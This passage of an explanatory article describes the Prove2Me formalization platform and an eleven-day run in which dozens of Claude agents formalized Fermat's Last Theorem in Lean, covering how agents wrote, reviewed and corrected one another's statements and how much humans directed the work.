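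The platform also has no merge queue. Neither agent has edited an existing file, so the two submissions cannot conflict, and the platform can check them in either order or at the same time. Anthropic says that using separate files sped up compilation and reduced the use of computing resources in the Fermat run.

Corrections do take more work under this system. If a card turns out to be wrong, an agent has to publish a new one, and somebody has to adapt every proof-sketch that used the old card.

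### Search, milestones and discussion

Agents working independently on Prove2Me can end up proving the same thing twice, so the platform has a tool for searching the cards' ordinary-language descriptions. An agent must search before it publishes a statement, and should write a new one only if no existing card will do. Contributors also earn credit when other people's proofs import their statements, which encourages them to write statements that others can use. Chen and colleagues call the growing collection Formalpedia. They expect it to hold specialized results built on general libraries such as Mathlib, and hope that some of it will eventually move into those libraries.

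Search is the third feature that Anthropic credits in the Fermat run, saying that reusing earlier results led to a simpler proof. But search covers only theorems that have cards. According to Anthropic, the finished proof also has about 533,000 supporting lemmas inside individual proof files, or 18 for every card. Agents could not find these by searching the descriptions, which is probably one reason they proved many small lemmas more than once.

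A mission has milestones for its most important intermediate results. Each milestone consists of a statement in ordinary language, usually copied word for word from the paper or textbook, and a link to the card that is its official Lean version. The person in charge of the mission chooses that card. An agent that needs the result imports the card instead of writing its own version.

Milestones address two problems that Gloeckle and colleagues had in their textbook project. Their agents wrote three versions of N-partitions, which they would have had no reason to do if there had been an official version to import. Comparing each milestone with its source at the start also makes later work less likely to rest on a mistake like the one in the Bender–Knuth definitions.

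Agents can also post messages in a discussion channel, which helps them share information that has no place on a card, such as an approach that failed. In one mission, two agents used the channel to exchange progress reports.

Agents can repair mistakes, as they did in the Sensitivity Conjecture mission. One agent submitted a proof-sketch that imported the card `gotsman_linial`, for Gotsman and Linial's result connecting the conjecture to hypercubes. A second agent disproved the card, because its statement lacked a condition for a boundary case. The first agent then published a corrected version, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, and the agents used it to finish that branch of the proof.

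The first proof-sketch's conclusion still followed from its imports, but the sketch had become useless because one of those imports was false. The platform marked the false card in red on the graph. A checked disproof on a card is much harder to overlook than a counterexample in a comment, like the one in the Bender–Knuth case, although an agent still has to write the correction.

### What humans check

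Lean does not check that a statement means what its author intended, and no person can read hundreds of thousands of statements. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Bourigault and colleagues in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the intended mathematics.

On Prove2Me, humans check only the core of a mission, which consists of its goal, the definitions the goal depends on, and the milestones. Agents can add any number of other lemmas without a human check.

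This is enough to protect the goal. If the goal's statement and definitions are right and Lean accepts a complete proof, then the goal is true, even if a lemma deep in the graph is badly stated. Such a lemma may be impossible to prove or may not help with anything, in which case the agents have wasted effort and the goal remains open.

A human captain proposes each mission but does not need to write any Lean. The captain's agent drafts the core statements, which can still change at this stage. The captain must then confirm them one by one. The platform compiles the confirmed drafts and publishes them as permanent cards. A moderator reviews the mission before it opens.

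Because many captains cannot read Lean well, a separate agent translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics. It sees the Lean code and the definitions but not the original source, so it cannot fill gaps with the intended meaning. The captain compares this translation, called a read-back, with the source.

One mission, on a problem of Paul Erdős, included a statement about sets of whole numbers from n + 1 to M. All the numbers in that range multiply to M!/n!, so if some of them multiply to n!, the rest multiply to M!/(n!)². The Lean statement was that a set with product n! exists exactly when a set with product M!/(n!)² exists. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its read-back that the code did not require the two sets to be complementary and that it allowed n = 0. Neither point makes the statement wrong, but a captain has to decide whether they matter and could easily miss them in the Lean code.

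The method still depends on the captain reading carefully and the translating agent describing the code correctly. It also doesn't protect against errors in the source, although agents may discover these when a lemma turns out to be false.

### The missions of June and July 2026

Between mid-June and the end of July, shortly before the Fermat run, contributors completed several missions, including the Sensitivity Conjecture. Chen and colleagues give figures for four others, with agent counts that include subagents (agents started by another agent).

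| Mission | Source | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Subscription cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion | Research paper by Candès and Recht | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | Lecture notes by Aspnes | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* | Textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* | Textbook by Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

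The human contributors used ordinary Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions, with models such as Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost was $200 per person, about the price of one month's subscription.

The mission on *Bandit Algorithms* produced slightly more code than Gloeckle and colleagues' formalization of a combinatorics textbook, which took about 30,000 agent runs and $100,000. The 250-fold difference in cost is not a reliable measure of Prove2Me's savings, because Gloeckle and colleagues estimated the price of every token their agents used, whereas a Prove2Me user's subscription costs the same however much of its allowance the user consumes. The books also differ in difficulty, and the number of lines does not show how much of a book a mission covered.

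More basically, Chen and colleagues caution that the missions cannot show whether the harness or the models made the difference. Their contributors had both a new harness and stronger models than Claude Opus 4.5, which Gloeckle and colleagues had used. Separating the two effects would require running the same model with different harnesses, which Chen and colleagues leave for future work.

In a separate small experiment, researchers at Anthropic used three personal Claude Max subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic reports that the agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

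These four missions were much smaller than the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The largest had little more than 1% as many lines as the Fermat proof, and none involved more than nine agents. They showed that agents could complete a project on the platform, but gave little indication of how well it would work with dozens of agents and 30,000 cards.

### What the Fermat run used

Anthropic attributes the success of the Fermat run to the graph, the separate files for statements and proofs, and the search tool. It does not mention the discussion channel, the credit system or the human audit as reasons.

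Anthropic's announcement of the Fermat run includes a diagram of key milestones from the agents' plan, grouped under three core theorems. In the design that Chen and colleagues describe, a human captain would have confirmed the Lean statement of each milestone. According to Anthropic, the only Lean that humans wrote in the Fermat run was the one-line statement of the theorem, and the agents wrote and checked all the intermediate statements.

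## The eleven days, 7 to 17 August 2026

The Fermat run started in the early hours of Friday 7 August and ended at 10:00 pm on Monday 17 August, US Eastern time. The agents started work before the root of the graph, the card for Fermat's Last Theorem, was added to the platform later on the first day.

Anthropic's timeline of the run includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning and written updates. Claude chose most of the excerpts, looking for important moments and notable reactions, and Anthropic replaced the agents' names. Readers can see the kinds of work the agents did, but they can't follow one agent through the run or tell how typical a moment was.

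A part of the proof closes when its top card and every card below it have accepted proofs. These are the main parts in the order in which they closed:

| Day | Date | What the agents finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 August | Existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes |
| 2 | 8 August | Mazur's torsion theorem for points of order 19; the switch between 3 and 5 |
| 5 | 11 August | Irreducibility of the Frey curve's mod p representation, from Mazur's work |
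| 8 | 14 August | The central level-switching step in Ribet's argument |
| 9 | 15 August | All sixteen Eichler–Shimura steps, except for one result beneath them |
| 11 | 17 August, 11:05 am | The Langlands–Tunnell theorem |
| 11 | 17 August, 10:00 pm | Ribet's level lowering, modularity lifting and Fermat's Last Theorem |

### The first five days

Taylor–Wiles primes are extra primes at which the modularity-lifting argument temporarily loosens its conditions. On Day 1 the agents proved that the primes they needed exist, along with the Frobenius density theorem, which this result depends on. So modularity lifting was the first branch with a finished part, although it was one of the last two to be finished.

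On Day 2 the agents finished one case of Mazur's torsion theorem, which limits the possible orders of rational points on elliptic curves. A point has order 19 if 19 copies of it add up to zero and no smaller number of copies does. An elliptic curve with such a point gives a solution to a particular polynomial equation in two unknowns. An explicit formula then turns that solution into a rational point on another elliptic curve:

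```text
y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15
```

This curve has only three rational points, namely (5, 9), (5, −10) and a point at infinity. Order 19 is therefore almost a separate problem, and the agents could settle it three days before the rest of Mazur's argument.

The agents had also proved the switch between the primes 3 and 5 by the end of Day 2. In Wiles's argument, the switch comes after the work at the prime 3, which starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. The agents proved the switch nine days before they proved that theorem. But at least one related card had to wait for the theorem. An agent noted on Day 11 that this card, labelled "LT SWITCH ROW", had closed together with Langlands–Tunnell.

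Anthropic lists no major result for Days 3 and 4, when some of the work went into approaches that failed. Early on Day 3, for example, an agent gave up its plan for a step about modular functions after another agent pointed out that the plan relied on a false claim about the functions' coefficients.

At 6:14 am on Day 5, an agent working on Mazur's argument needed to classify the line bundles on a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. A line bundle attaches a one-dimensional space to every point of a curve. The agent got stuck on a general approach, then found a simpler one. Every line bundle is trivial on a suitable piece of either line, so the agent only needed to record how the two trivial bundles match where the lines meet, which takes one nonzero number per crossing point.

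In the afternoon, an agent on the Langlands–Tunnell branch was trying to prove that an operator is compact, in order to show that a certain space of functions has finite dimension. It realized that it did not need compactness, because a more direct argument by Godement gives the result. At 6:09 pm, an agent was checking whether the prime 5, a known special case in the Taylor–Wiles argument, caused a problem for the proof, but it did not.

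At 9:40 pm the platform marked Mazur's result on the Eisenstein quotient as proved. It says that a certain geometric object built from a modular curve has only finitely many rational points, and the irreducibility of the Frey curve's representation relies on it. About three minutes later, three agents noticed the change within 25 seconds of each other. One wrote that the whole day had been about this milestone, and another that the team had aimed at it that night. So at least some agents were concentrating on the same branch, even though any agent could take any open leaf. Tianyi Peng had also asked them to push this branch at some point in the run.

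About five hours later, after a remark by a human reviewer, an agent read back through the statements in the finished branch to work out whether the team had used Mazur's 1977 argument or his 1978 one. The agent had the impression that people usually cite the later one for the Frey curve, but it concluded that the team had followed the earlier one. The agents had finished the branch without all having the same overall account of it.

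### Days 6 to 11

Ribet's theorem needs two results, irreducibility and modularity. The agents proved irreducibility on Day 5 but did not prove modularity until the last evening. In the meantime, they worked on the proof of Ribet's theorem itself. Early on Day 7, an agent was checking another agent's statement about the Jacobian of a modular curve, a higher-dimensional object that encodes much of the curve's arithmetic. The agents finished the central step of Ribet's argument the next day, but the rest of level lowering still relied on unproved statements.

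By Day 9 the agents had all sixteen steps needed for the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which connects the coefficients of modular forms to the symmetries of the representations built from them. All sixteen depended on one foundational result that nobody had proved yet. In AutoformBot, the agents could not have started on these steps until that result was complete.

The branches also shared foundations. Mazur's and Ribet's arguments both use Jacobians of modular curves, which Mathlib lacked and the agents had to build. A gap in such a foundation could block several branches at once, even if agents had finished everything that depended on it.

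The closing dates are a poor measure of how much effort each branch took, because Anthropic has not published when agents started on each one or how many worked on it. They do show that the agents did not finish the branches in the order of the printed argument. Langlands–Tunnell comes at the beginning of Wiles's proof, but the agents finished it eleven hours before the end of the run, three days after the central step of Ribet's theorem.

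### Counting the theorems

The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by Day 2, more than 10,000 by Day 6 and about 30,300 by the end. They averaged about 2,000 a day between Day 2 and Day 6, and roughly 3,700 a day after that. Anthropic does not explain the increase. The agents had more finished lemmas to build on as the run went on, but there may also have been more agents, or they may have split the work into smaller cards.

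The number of theorems proved is a poor guide to how close the proof was to completion, because one card may need two lines of proof and another several thousand. On Day 6 the agents had proved about a third of their eventual total, but they had finished only one of the three deep named theorems, Mazur's. Ribet's and Langlands–Tunnell were still unfinished.

Anthropic's chart of the running total has a dip on Day 7, although a proved theorem cannot become unproved. The chart counts only proved cards in the root's dependency graph. A card can therefore drop out of the count when the graph switches to a new proof above it that does not need it. Here is a made-up example, in which T is a theorem somewhere below the root:

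```text
Before:   T imports A, which has 40 cards below it
          T imports B, which has 10 cards below it

After:    T imports B, which has 10 cards below it
          T imports C, which has  5 cards below it
```

Suppose agents have proved all these cards, none of them overlap, and nothing else uses A. The chart first counts T, A, B and the 50 cards below them, 53 in total. Then an agent finds a proof of T that uses C instead of A. The chart now counts T, B, C and 15 other cards, 18 in total. The platform as a whole has gained six proved cards, but the chart has fallen by 35.

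Anthropic describes the dip as a rewiring of this kind and says that no work was lost, but does not say which proofs changed. The cards that dropped out remained proved and available for other proofs, though some may never have been used again. At the end of the run, about 30,300 theorems had proofs on the platform and 29,511 of them were in the final graph, so at most about 800 of the dropped cards could have stayed out of it.

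Accounts of the run give different totals because some count all 30,300 theorems that the agents proved, while others count only the 29,511 that the final theorem uses. Anthropic's announcement and Columbia DAPLab's post round the second figure to 29,500.

Only about 2.6% of the proved theorems went unused, but this figure does not cover all the wasted work. It leaves out false cards, cards that agents abandoned before proving them, failed proof attempts, and any time that agents spent on a second proof of the same card.

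### How the agents divided the work

The agents wrote the statements and proved them. Before anyone started proving a statement, agents who hadn't written it usually checked that it was true.

For example, the agent responsible for a card about the geometry of modular curves near their cusps (the points added to fill the curves' holes) wrote an update on the evening of Day 10. By then it had written and compiled the main proof, which relied on two difficult statements.

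- The first statement turned out to need a lot of analysis that nobody had formalized. The agent set it aside and wrote an algebraic version instead, which two reviewers then had in hand.
- The second concerned whether certain coefficients are integral. A reviewer suggested that it followed in a few lines from two lemmas that were already on the platform. The agent confirmed this and began writing the proof.

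The same agent had thus written statements, proved theorems and planned what to do next, while others reviewed its work. Because Anthropic replaced the agents' names, it is hard to tell whether any of them only reviewed.

Agents also asked each other for specific help. On Day 8, one agent proposed a test case for Ribet's level-switching step and asked a second to verify a number in it, and a third worked out the number independently. On Day 10, an agent handed over a hard step it had been responsible for, and the agent that took it on finished it for a third agent, whose card depended on that step.

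The agents made up short labels, such as N1 or WM2, to keep track of important cards. Some labels included a version number, as in "P2 v6" and "E1 ed.3". Every correction required a new card, and the version number let other agents see which card was current.

On Day 9 such a correction led to a series of closures like the one that would end the run, but smaller. At 10:10 am an agent found that a statement beneath P2 was false. By 12:54 pm the agents had replaced it, and the cards P1, E1 and P2 had closed one after another.

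Less is known about the Claude Code-based harness that ran the agents. The excerpts show that agents compiled Lean and read its error messages, queried the platform directly for the status of a card, ran programs that went through the graph from the root down, sent each other messages, and reported to a chat that the human team could read. On Day 9, one agent worked out that Lean kept reporting an "ambiguous term" because Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` for both a function and a family of groups, and the file had opened both namespaces. The agent decided to write out the full name.

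Anthropic has said that there were dozens of agents but has not published the exact number. It also has not said whether the number changed during the run, whether one agent led the others, what instructions they started with, or what the harness did when an agent's context window filled up. These gaps make it hard to judge how efficient the team was. If "dozens" means 24 to 96 agents, each proved an average of about 29 to 115 theorems a day.

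### Estimates in days, weeks and months

In their shared plan and their updates, the agents estimated the remaining work in days, weeks or months and called particularly hard steps "walls". Three of these estimates were badly wrong.

On the morning of Day 5, the plan still gave one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem. At about 3:30 pm the agents changed this to between a few days and a week, and they finished about six hours later. Even the morning's low estimate of one week was at least seven times too long. One agent had already given the shorter estimate earlier in the day, so the plan also lagged behind what individual agents knew. This matters if other agents were using the plan to choose their work.

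The second error was in the opposite direction and concerned the lemma from Day 4 that one agent had estimated would take a few days, although its proof relied on Ribet's level lowering, which the project expected to take months. Every elliptic curve has a discriminant, a number whose prime factors are the primes at which the curve behaves badly. According to the lemma, for a given prime p, some other prime q divides the discriminant a number of times that is not a multiple of p. The Taylor–Wiles argument uses such a q to make sure that the curve's mod p representation has enough symmetries.

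The agent that checked this estimate late that evening found these steps in the proposed proof:

1. Suppose there is no such q.
2. Then Ribet's theorem lowers the level of the representation all the way to 1.
3. No modular form of the required kind exists at level 1, which is a contradiction.

This is nearly the same as the end of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the level drops to 2. As written, the lemma would also have delayed part of the modularity-lifting branch until Ribet's branch was finished.

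The agent then looked for a shortcut. The Frey curve's discriminant, in its simplest form, is

```text
Δ = (abc)²ᵖ / 2⁸
```

If an odd prime q divides abc exactly k times, it divides Δ exactly 2pk times, which is a multiple of p. But if 2 divides abc exactly k times, it divides Δ exactly 2pk − 8 times, which is not a multiple of p because the odd prime p does not divide 8. The prime q = 2 therefore works for the Frey curve.

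But the card covered a much larger class of elliptic curves, for which this calculation does not help. To use the shortcut, the agents would have needed a separate card for the Frey curve alone. Anthropic does not say whether the agents published one.

The agent was right about the dependence, but the estimate that level lowering would take months was also wrong. The agents finished it within seven days.

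The third case, from the Langlands–Tunnell branch, concerned new vectors at the primes where the representations in that part of the proof are hardest to handle. New vectors are distinguished elements of those representations. At noon on Day 10, one agent handed this step to another with an estimate that it would take weeks. The second agent wrote a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted on the first attempt at 2:16 pm. Another agent's card, which relied on this result, closed four minutes later.

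The agent that wrote the proof said it went so quickly mostly because one of the agent's own proofs from Friday, two days earlier, already contained the hard part "in disguise". The earlier proof was of a different statement, so a search of the platform's descriptions could easily have missed it. The agent that made the estimate presumably didn't know the work already existed.

The estimate for the statement about integral coefficients, later on Day 10, was too high for much the same reason, since two finished lemmas already contained most of the proof. How long a step takes depends a great deal on what is already on the platform. This can also make a short argument expensive. On Day 9, an agent had to show that the size n of a certain group of symmetries divides a number m. It found an attractive argument:

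1. A certain function has exactly m zeros on a circle, counting repeated zeros separately.
2. The symmetries move these zeros around, and none of them except the identity leaves a zero in place.
3. The zeros therefore come in groups of n, and so n divides m.

The first step would have needed a proof in Lean, but the platform only had a theorem that the number of zeros is finite. Proving the exact count would have taken too much work, so the agent went back to its original plan.

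We cannot calculate an average error from these cases, because Claude mostly selected the excerpts for being notable, so accurate estimates were less likely to appear. It is also unclear whether "weeks" meant one agent's time or the whole team's. Still, overestimates and underestimates had different consequences. Any agent was free to start on a step and could discover that way that its estimate was too long, but when an estimate was too short, a dependence on another branch could go unnoticed until somebody read the proposed proof closely.

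### The last open leaf

On the morning of Day 11, the agents proved the cuspidal case of Langlands–Tunnell, the last missing part of that theorem. The platform marked Langlands–Tunnell as proved at 11:05 am. Modularity lifting and Ribet's level lowering were still open.

The graph kept changing until late in the day. At 5:51 pm an agent was still writing new statements for its part of the proof. At 8:25 pm, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent rechecked a lemma it had approved earlier and agreed with another agent that the lemma was false as written.

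At about 10:00 pm the platform accepted a proof of the last open leaf. The agents had already written the proofs above it, so the platform closed the remaining cards automatically, one after another. The changes went up through both Ribet's level lowering and modularity lifting, so the last leaf must have been below both. Within seconds they reached `FLT.fermatLastTheorem`, the card the root's proof relied on. The platform marked the root as proved at 10:00:57 pm.

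The agents found out at different times. Thirty-nine seconds after the last leaf closed, one agent saw that no open leaves remained below the root and decided to query the cards above that leaf every ten seconds. Over the next minute, four others read the root's status. At 10:04 pm another agent was puzzled to find that the last step below the root had closed, because it had recorded that step as unproved during a pass through the graph three minutes earlier. It told itself not to jump to conclusions and queried both cards again.

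At 10:25 pm a person on the team asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent replied that every card in the graph had a proof on Prove2Me, and that the first results of an independent recheck would come the next morning.

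## How the agents checked one another's statements

In the Fermat run, humans wrote only the statement of the final theorem, and the agents wrote all the others. (In November, by contrast, Martin and colleagues gave the agents 60 statements in advance.) Chen and colleagues warn that agents' statements may be false, ill-defined or hallucinated. The platform does not catch such errors when an agent publishes a card, because a new card only has to compile.

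Suppose an agent wants to prove that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is always divisible by 6, and needs a lemma that n(n + 1) is even. Here are the right lemma and three bad versions of it:

```lean
-- The lemma the proof needs
theorem needed (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry

-- False: for n = 1 the product is 2
theorem too_strong (n : Nat) : 4 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry

-- True, but covers only even n
theorem too_weak (n : Nat) (h : 2 ∣ n) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry

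-- True, but no n satisfies the hypothesis
theorem vacuous (n : Nat) (h : n < n) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
```

All four compile. The false one can waste the most work. Every multiple of 4 is even, so an agent can use `too_strong` in a correct proof-sketch of the main theorem, and the platform will accept it. The branch then seems to need only a proof of `too_strong`, which does not exist. If agents split `too_strong` into smaller cards, at least one of those must also be false.

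The last two versions are easy to prove, but an agent that later tries to use one of them in the main proof finds that it does not cover odd numbers.

As in any Prove2Me mission, none of these mistakes could make Lean accept a false final theorem, because Lean's kernel checks the proof. Review helps agents avoid wasting work on flawed intermediate statements.

For the same reason, the intermediate statements did not have to match the published ones. Asher compared parts of the released code with the papers and found several differences. For example, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor call a mod p representation modular if it comes from a modular form. The Lean definition covers only Frey curves and compares the modular form's coefficients with the curve's point counts. Asher did not prove in Lean that this definition implies the papers' version. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out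 to be a mathematical error.

### Checking a statement without proving it

Anthropic says that the agents usually checked a statement before any of them worked on it, and that this caught several false statements early. A review can be much quicker than a proof, because a reviewer may rely on published tables, numerical checks and remembered theorems, none of which Lean accepts.

On Day 2, for example, an agent reviewed the statements for points of order 19. One of them said that a certain formula always gives a point on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. The formula is x = N/D and y = (S − D²)/(2D²), where N, D and S are calculated from a solution of the original equation. The agent substituted these into the curve's equation, multiplied both sides by 4D⁴ and found that the statement is true if D is not zero and

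```text
S² = D(4N³ + 4N²D − 36ND² − 59D³)
```

For this last equation, the agent relied on an identity that it took to be numerically verified. Another statement listed the curve's three rational points. The agent confirmed by substitution that two of them lie on the curve, and cited the number theorist John Cremona for the claim that the only other one is the point at infinity.

Agents also checked statements while planning how to prove them. Early on Day 7, an agent was looking at a card about two representations, each of which assigns a 2 × 2 matrix modulo p to every symmetry in a group. The card assumed that the matrices' traces agree, up to a certain twist. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and two matrices with the same trace can have different determinants, so the agent asked whether this was enough information. It was, because the traces of the squares agree too, and together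 they determine the determinant:

```text
det A = ((tr A)² − tr(A²)) / 2
```

The card required p ≠ 2 because dividing by 2 is impossible modulo 2. The agent also noticed that for many values of one exponent in the card, no modular form could satisfy the hypothesis, so the card was vacuously true in those cases. This is harmless if the cards above it do not depend on those cases.

Reviewers sometimes relied heavily on memory. Later that morning, an agent approved the mathematics of a statement about modular Jacobians using a result of Ribet's that it was "fairly confident" it remembered. On Day 8, an agent checked another's claim that a certain class number is 2. It first recalled that the number was 1, but this conflicted with a formula of Eichler's. The formula adds a fraction 1/u for each class, where u is the size of a group of units, and the total had to be 5/12. No single fraction 1/u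 equals 5/12, so there had to be more than one class. The agent then wrote that it would just trust the other agent's answer, but went on to confirm it from the number of supersingular elliptic curves in characteristic 11. It knew the expected answer throughout, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a calculation by an agent that had not seen the number.

### Mistakes that other agents caught

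The first mistake in Anthropic's excerpts was an assumption in the plan about modular functions that an agent gave up early on Day 3. The agent had written the functions as power series in a variable q. It had assumed that each function in a certain family has coefficients with bounded denominators, meaning that multiplying the whole series by a single whole number removes every fraction.

Another agent objected, and the first agent tested the function 1/(pj + 1), where p is a prime and j is a standard modular function whose series starts with 1/q. Using only that first term gives

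```text
1/(p/q + 1) = q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …
```

The denominators are p, p², p³ and so on, so no whole number clears them all. The other terms of j change the coefficients, but the powers of p in the denominators still grow. The agent noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be provable by another method. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but only after the agent had tried to formalize it.

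The mistake on Day 9 was a false statement, the card beneath P2 that the agents called K1. They replaced the card and closed the whole branch within 2 hours and 44 minutes of finding the mistake.

The quick recovery suggests that most of the work in the branch was still usable. That would make sense if K1 only lacked a condition, as `gotsman_linial` did in the Sensitivity Conjecture mission, but Anthropic has not published K1 or explained why it was false. P2 was already on its sixth version and E1, another card in the branch, was on its third, so the agents had probably revised the branch before. It is unclear how much time they had spent on K1 by then.

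One reviewer approved a lemma about "model domination" that was false. Another agent found a counterexample by working out a case that the reviewer had "argued instead of computed". The reviewer reported its own mistake to the team in a written update at 7:54 am on Day 11. Nobody had yet written a proof that used the lemma, so the second check took little work compared with what it may have saved.

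### An error about cancelling r

Another reviewer's mistake came to light at 8:25 that evening, and this time the excerpt includes the mathematics.

The lemma concerned abelian schemes, which are geometric objects whose points can be added together, as on an elliptic curve. For a whole number r, the point rP is P added to itself r times. In simplified form, the lemma involved two maps F and G into such an object, with

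```text
rF(x) = rG(x)   for every point x
```

The reviewer had cancelled r from both sides and concluded that F = G. This works for ordinary numbers, but an abelian scheme usually has points T, other than zero, for which rT = 0. For any point P,

```text
r(P + T) = rP + rT = rP
```

although P + T and P are different points. So if F(x) is always G(x) + T, the equation holds but the two maps are not the same. The curve in the order-19 argument is an example with r = 3. Multiplying any of its rational points by 3 gives the point at infinity, which is the zero of the addition.

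The reviewer had mixed up two situations:

| Order of the steps | What is known | Can one cancel r? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by r, then apply the map | F(rx) = G(rx) for every x | Yes |
| Apply the map, then multiply by r | rF(x) = rG(x) for every x | Not in general |

Cancelling is allowed in the first row because every point is r times some point, if coordinates can come from a large enough number system. F and G therefore agree everywhere. In the second row, multiplication by r can send different points to the same place, so F and G can differ and still give the same result after multiplication.

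Another agent objected to the lemma, and its counterexample was a shift by a point like T. The reviewer went back over its argument:

1. It started to repeat its original justification, then noticed that multiplication by r came last, so the justification did not apply.
2. It looked for another way to save the lemma. Suppose F and G both respect addition, so that F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y), and likewise for G. Then their difference also respects addition, and r times the difference is always zero. Only finitely many points T have rT = 0, and the difference cannot jump from one to another as x varies, so it is constant. It is zero at x = 0, and therefore everywhere, which gives F = G.
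3. It checked whether the lemma guaranteed that the maps respect addition. It did not. One map was built from an isomorphism that only had to preserve the geometric shape, and shifting every point by T does that too.

The reviewer concluded that the lemma was false as written. It also checked a second claim in the same group of statements and found that the objection did not affect that claim. It then wrote that it had missed the error and "must post a correction promptly". Anthropic does not include the correction.

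At 5:51 pm the same day, an agent had made almost the same mistake while writing its own statements. To check that a certain map is unique, it cancelled a multiplication that came last. It noticed the error at once and rearranged the equation so that the multiplication came first, where cancelling is allowed.

All the agents ran on the same model, so they may tend to make the same mistakes, and several reviewers could miss the same error. Two similar slips in one evening are only weak evidence of this, especially since the same agent may have made both. In the 8:25 pm case, the second reviewer caught what the first had missed.

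### How often review failed

Anthropic does not report how many statements the agents reviewed, how many were false or how many false ones passed. It says that agents "usually" checked a statement first, so some may have gone unreviewed.

The excerpts cannot fill this gap because Claude mostly chose notable moments. They are more likely to include a mistake that somebody caught than a false statement that every reviewer missed, which might leave only a series of failed proofs. Anthropic also says it has not independently verified the mathematical claims in the excerpts, so even the examples of successful review rest partly on the agents' own reasoning.

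The finished proof does not show how many false statements the agents published, because it contains only cards that agents managed to prove. The number of cards they disproved or abandoned would give a better idea, but Anthropic has not released those figures, or the share of the six billion output tokens that went into review. In the textbook project by Gloeckle and colleagues, wrong definitions got through despite extensive review.

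The excerpts show that one approval was not always enough. On the last day alone, another agent found that two lemmas a reviewer had approved were false. Asher also used two AI agents to audit the finished code. One compared each part of a paper with the Lean version, and the other challenged the first agent's report. This second check also led to corrections.

### Reporting that the theorem was proved

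When the platform marked the root as proved, several agents checked the result before reporting it. One wrote that it should verify the status with its own query before posting anything. At 10:19 pm, another called the result "a momentous claim" and planned to query the root again, along with the platform's record of the proofs beneath it. A third had already called it a historic moment, but added "modulo re-check".

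Agents could use these queries to catch a misreading or an out-of-date record, such as the one that confused an agent at 10:04 pm, but not an error by the platform itself, because they were all querying the same platform.

The agents recognized this limit. Before answering the question in the team's chat at 10:25 pm, one agent planned a short reply that would avoid "over-claiming to colleagues". The written update explained that the platform had checked each proof separately and taken the statements it imported for granted. It listed what the team still had to do:

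- Recompile every card from source, outside the platform.
- Confirm that each proof has exactly the type of its card.
- Confirm that each proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and the cards it declares.
- Check that the dependency graph has no loops and that nothing in it is left without a proof.
- Run the proofs through Lean's kernel again.
- Build everything as one Lean project, so that Lean itself can list the axioms behind the final theorem.

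Until the recheck came back clean, the agent wrote, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

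## Human direction, tokens and cost

People made most of their decisions about the Fermat run before it started. Tianyi Peng set out to test whether Claude could make progress on the theorem, and the result went further than he expected, according to Anthropic. A small team at the company launched the run. After that, people occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean.

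| Decision or task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the theorem | Peng |
| Building Prove2Me | Peng and four academic colleagues |
| Launching the run | A small team at Anthropic |
| Stating the final theorem in Lean | People |
| Writing and checking the other statements | Agents |
| Proving the statements | Agents |
| Choosing what to work on next | Agents, with occasional comments from people |
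| Choosing the 1995 exposition as the route | Anthropic has not said |

Chen and colleagues write that formalization still requires human judgement to choose what is worth formalizing, divide it into milestones, and decide whether a Lean statement means what it should. In the Fermat run, people chose the goal but wrote only one statement themselves, that of the final theorem. It is unclear who chose the milestones, though much of the division was already in the 1995 exposition, which splits the argument into named theorems.

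### What people told the agents

Anthropic says the human mathematical input consisted of occasional high-level instructions from Peng, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority."

A scheme is a very general kind of geometric object defined by equations, and many schemes still make sense modulo a prime. For example, the point (5, 9) on the curve from the order-19 argument becomes (2, 0) modulo 3, which still solves the curve's equation modulo 3. Mathematicians can also describe the Jacobian of a modular curve using complex numbers, but that description cannot be reduced modulo 3. Mazur's and Ribet's arguments both study Jacobians modulo primes, so the agents needed the scheme version for both branches.

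Peng's comment was about priorities, but it also named the kind of definition to build. Anthropic does not include the earlier messages, so he may only have been repeating the name of a task in the agents' plan.

The other instruction was "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." Anthropic added the bracketed words and doesn't say when the instruction was sent. If Peng sent it before the evening of Day 5, it may help explain why several agents were watching that branch when it closed.

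Instructions like these could change which open leaves the agents worked on first. That order can matter a great deal when one unfinished foundation holds up several branches.

A third message, a remark from the human reviewer about the mathematics, led an agent to reread the finished Mazur branch on Day 6. Judging by the agent's response, the reviewer had pointed out that the argument was not the one usually cited for the Frey curve. The usual argument uses a formal immersion, a condition on how the modular curve maps into another object near a cusp. The agent found no step that needed this condition and agreed with the reviewer.

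So at least one person understood the branch well enough to recognize its argument during the run. The remark came too late to help the agents finish the branch, but it shows that people did more than set priorities.

The only other human message in Anthropic's account is the question on the last evening about whether the whole theorem was now formalized. These other messages show that there was more human input than the "two sentences" described in one heading of The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic has not published the team's chat, the number of messages or the agents' initial instructions.

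### Did Claude work "largely autonomously"?

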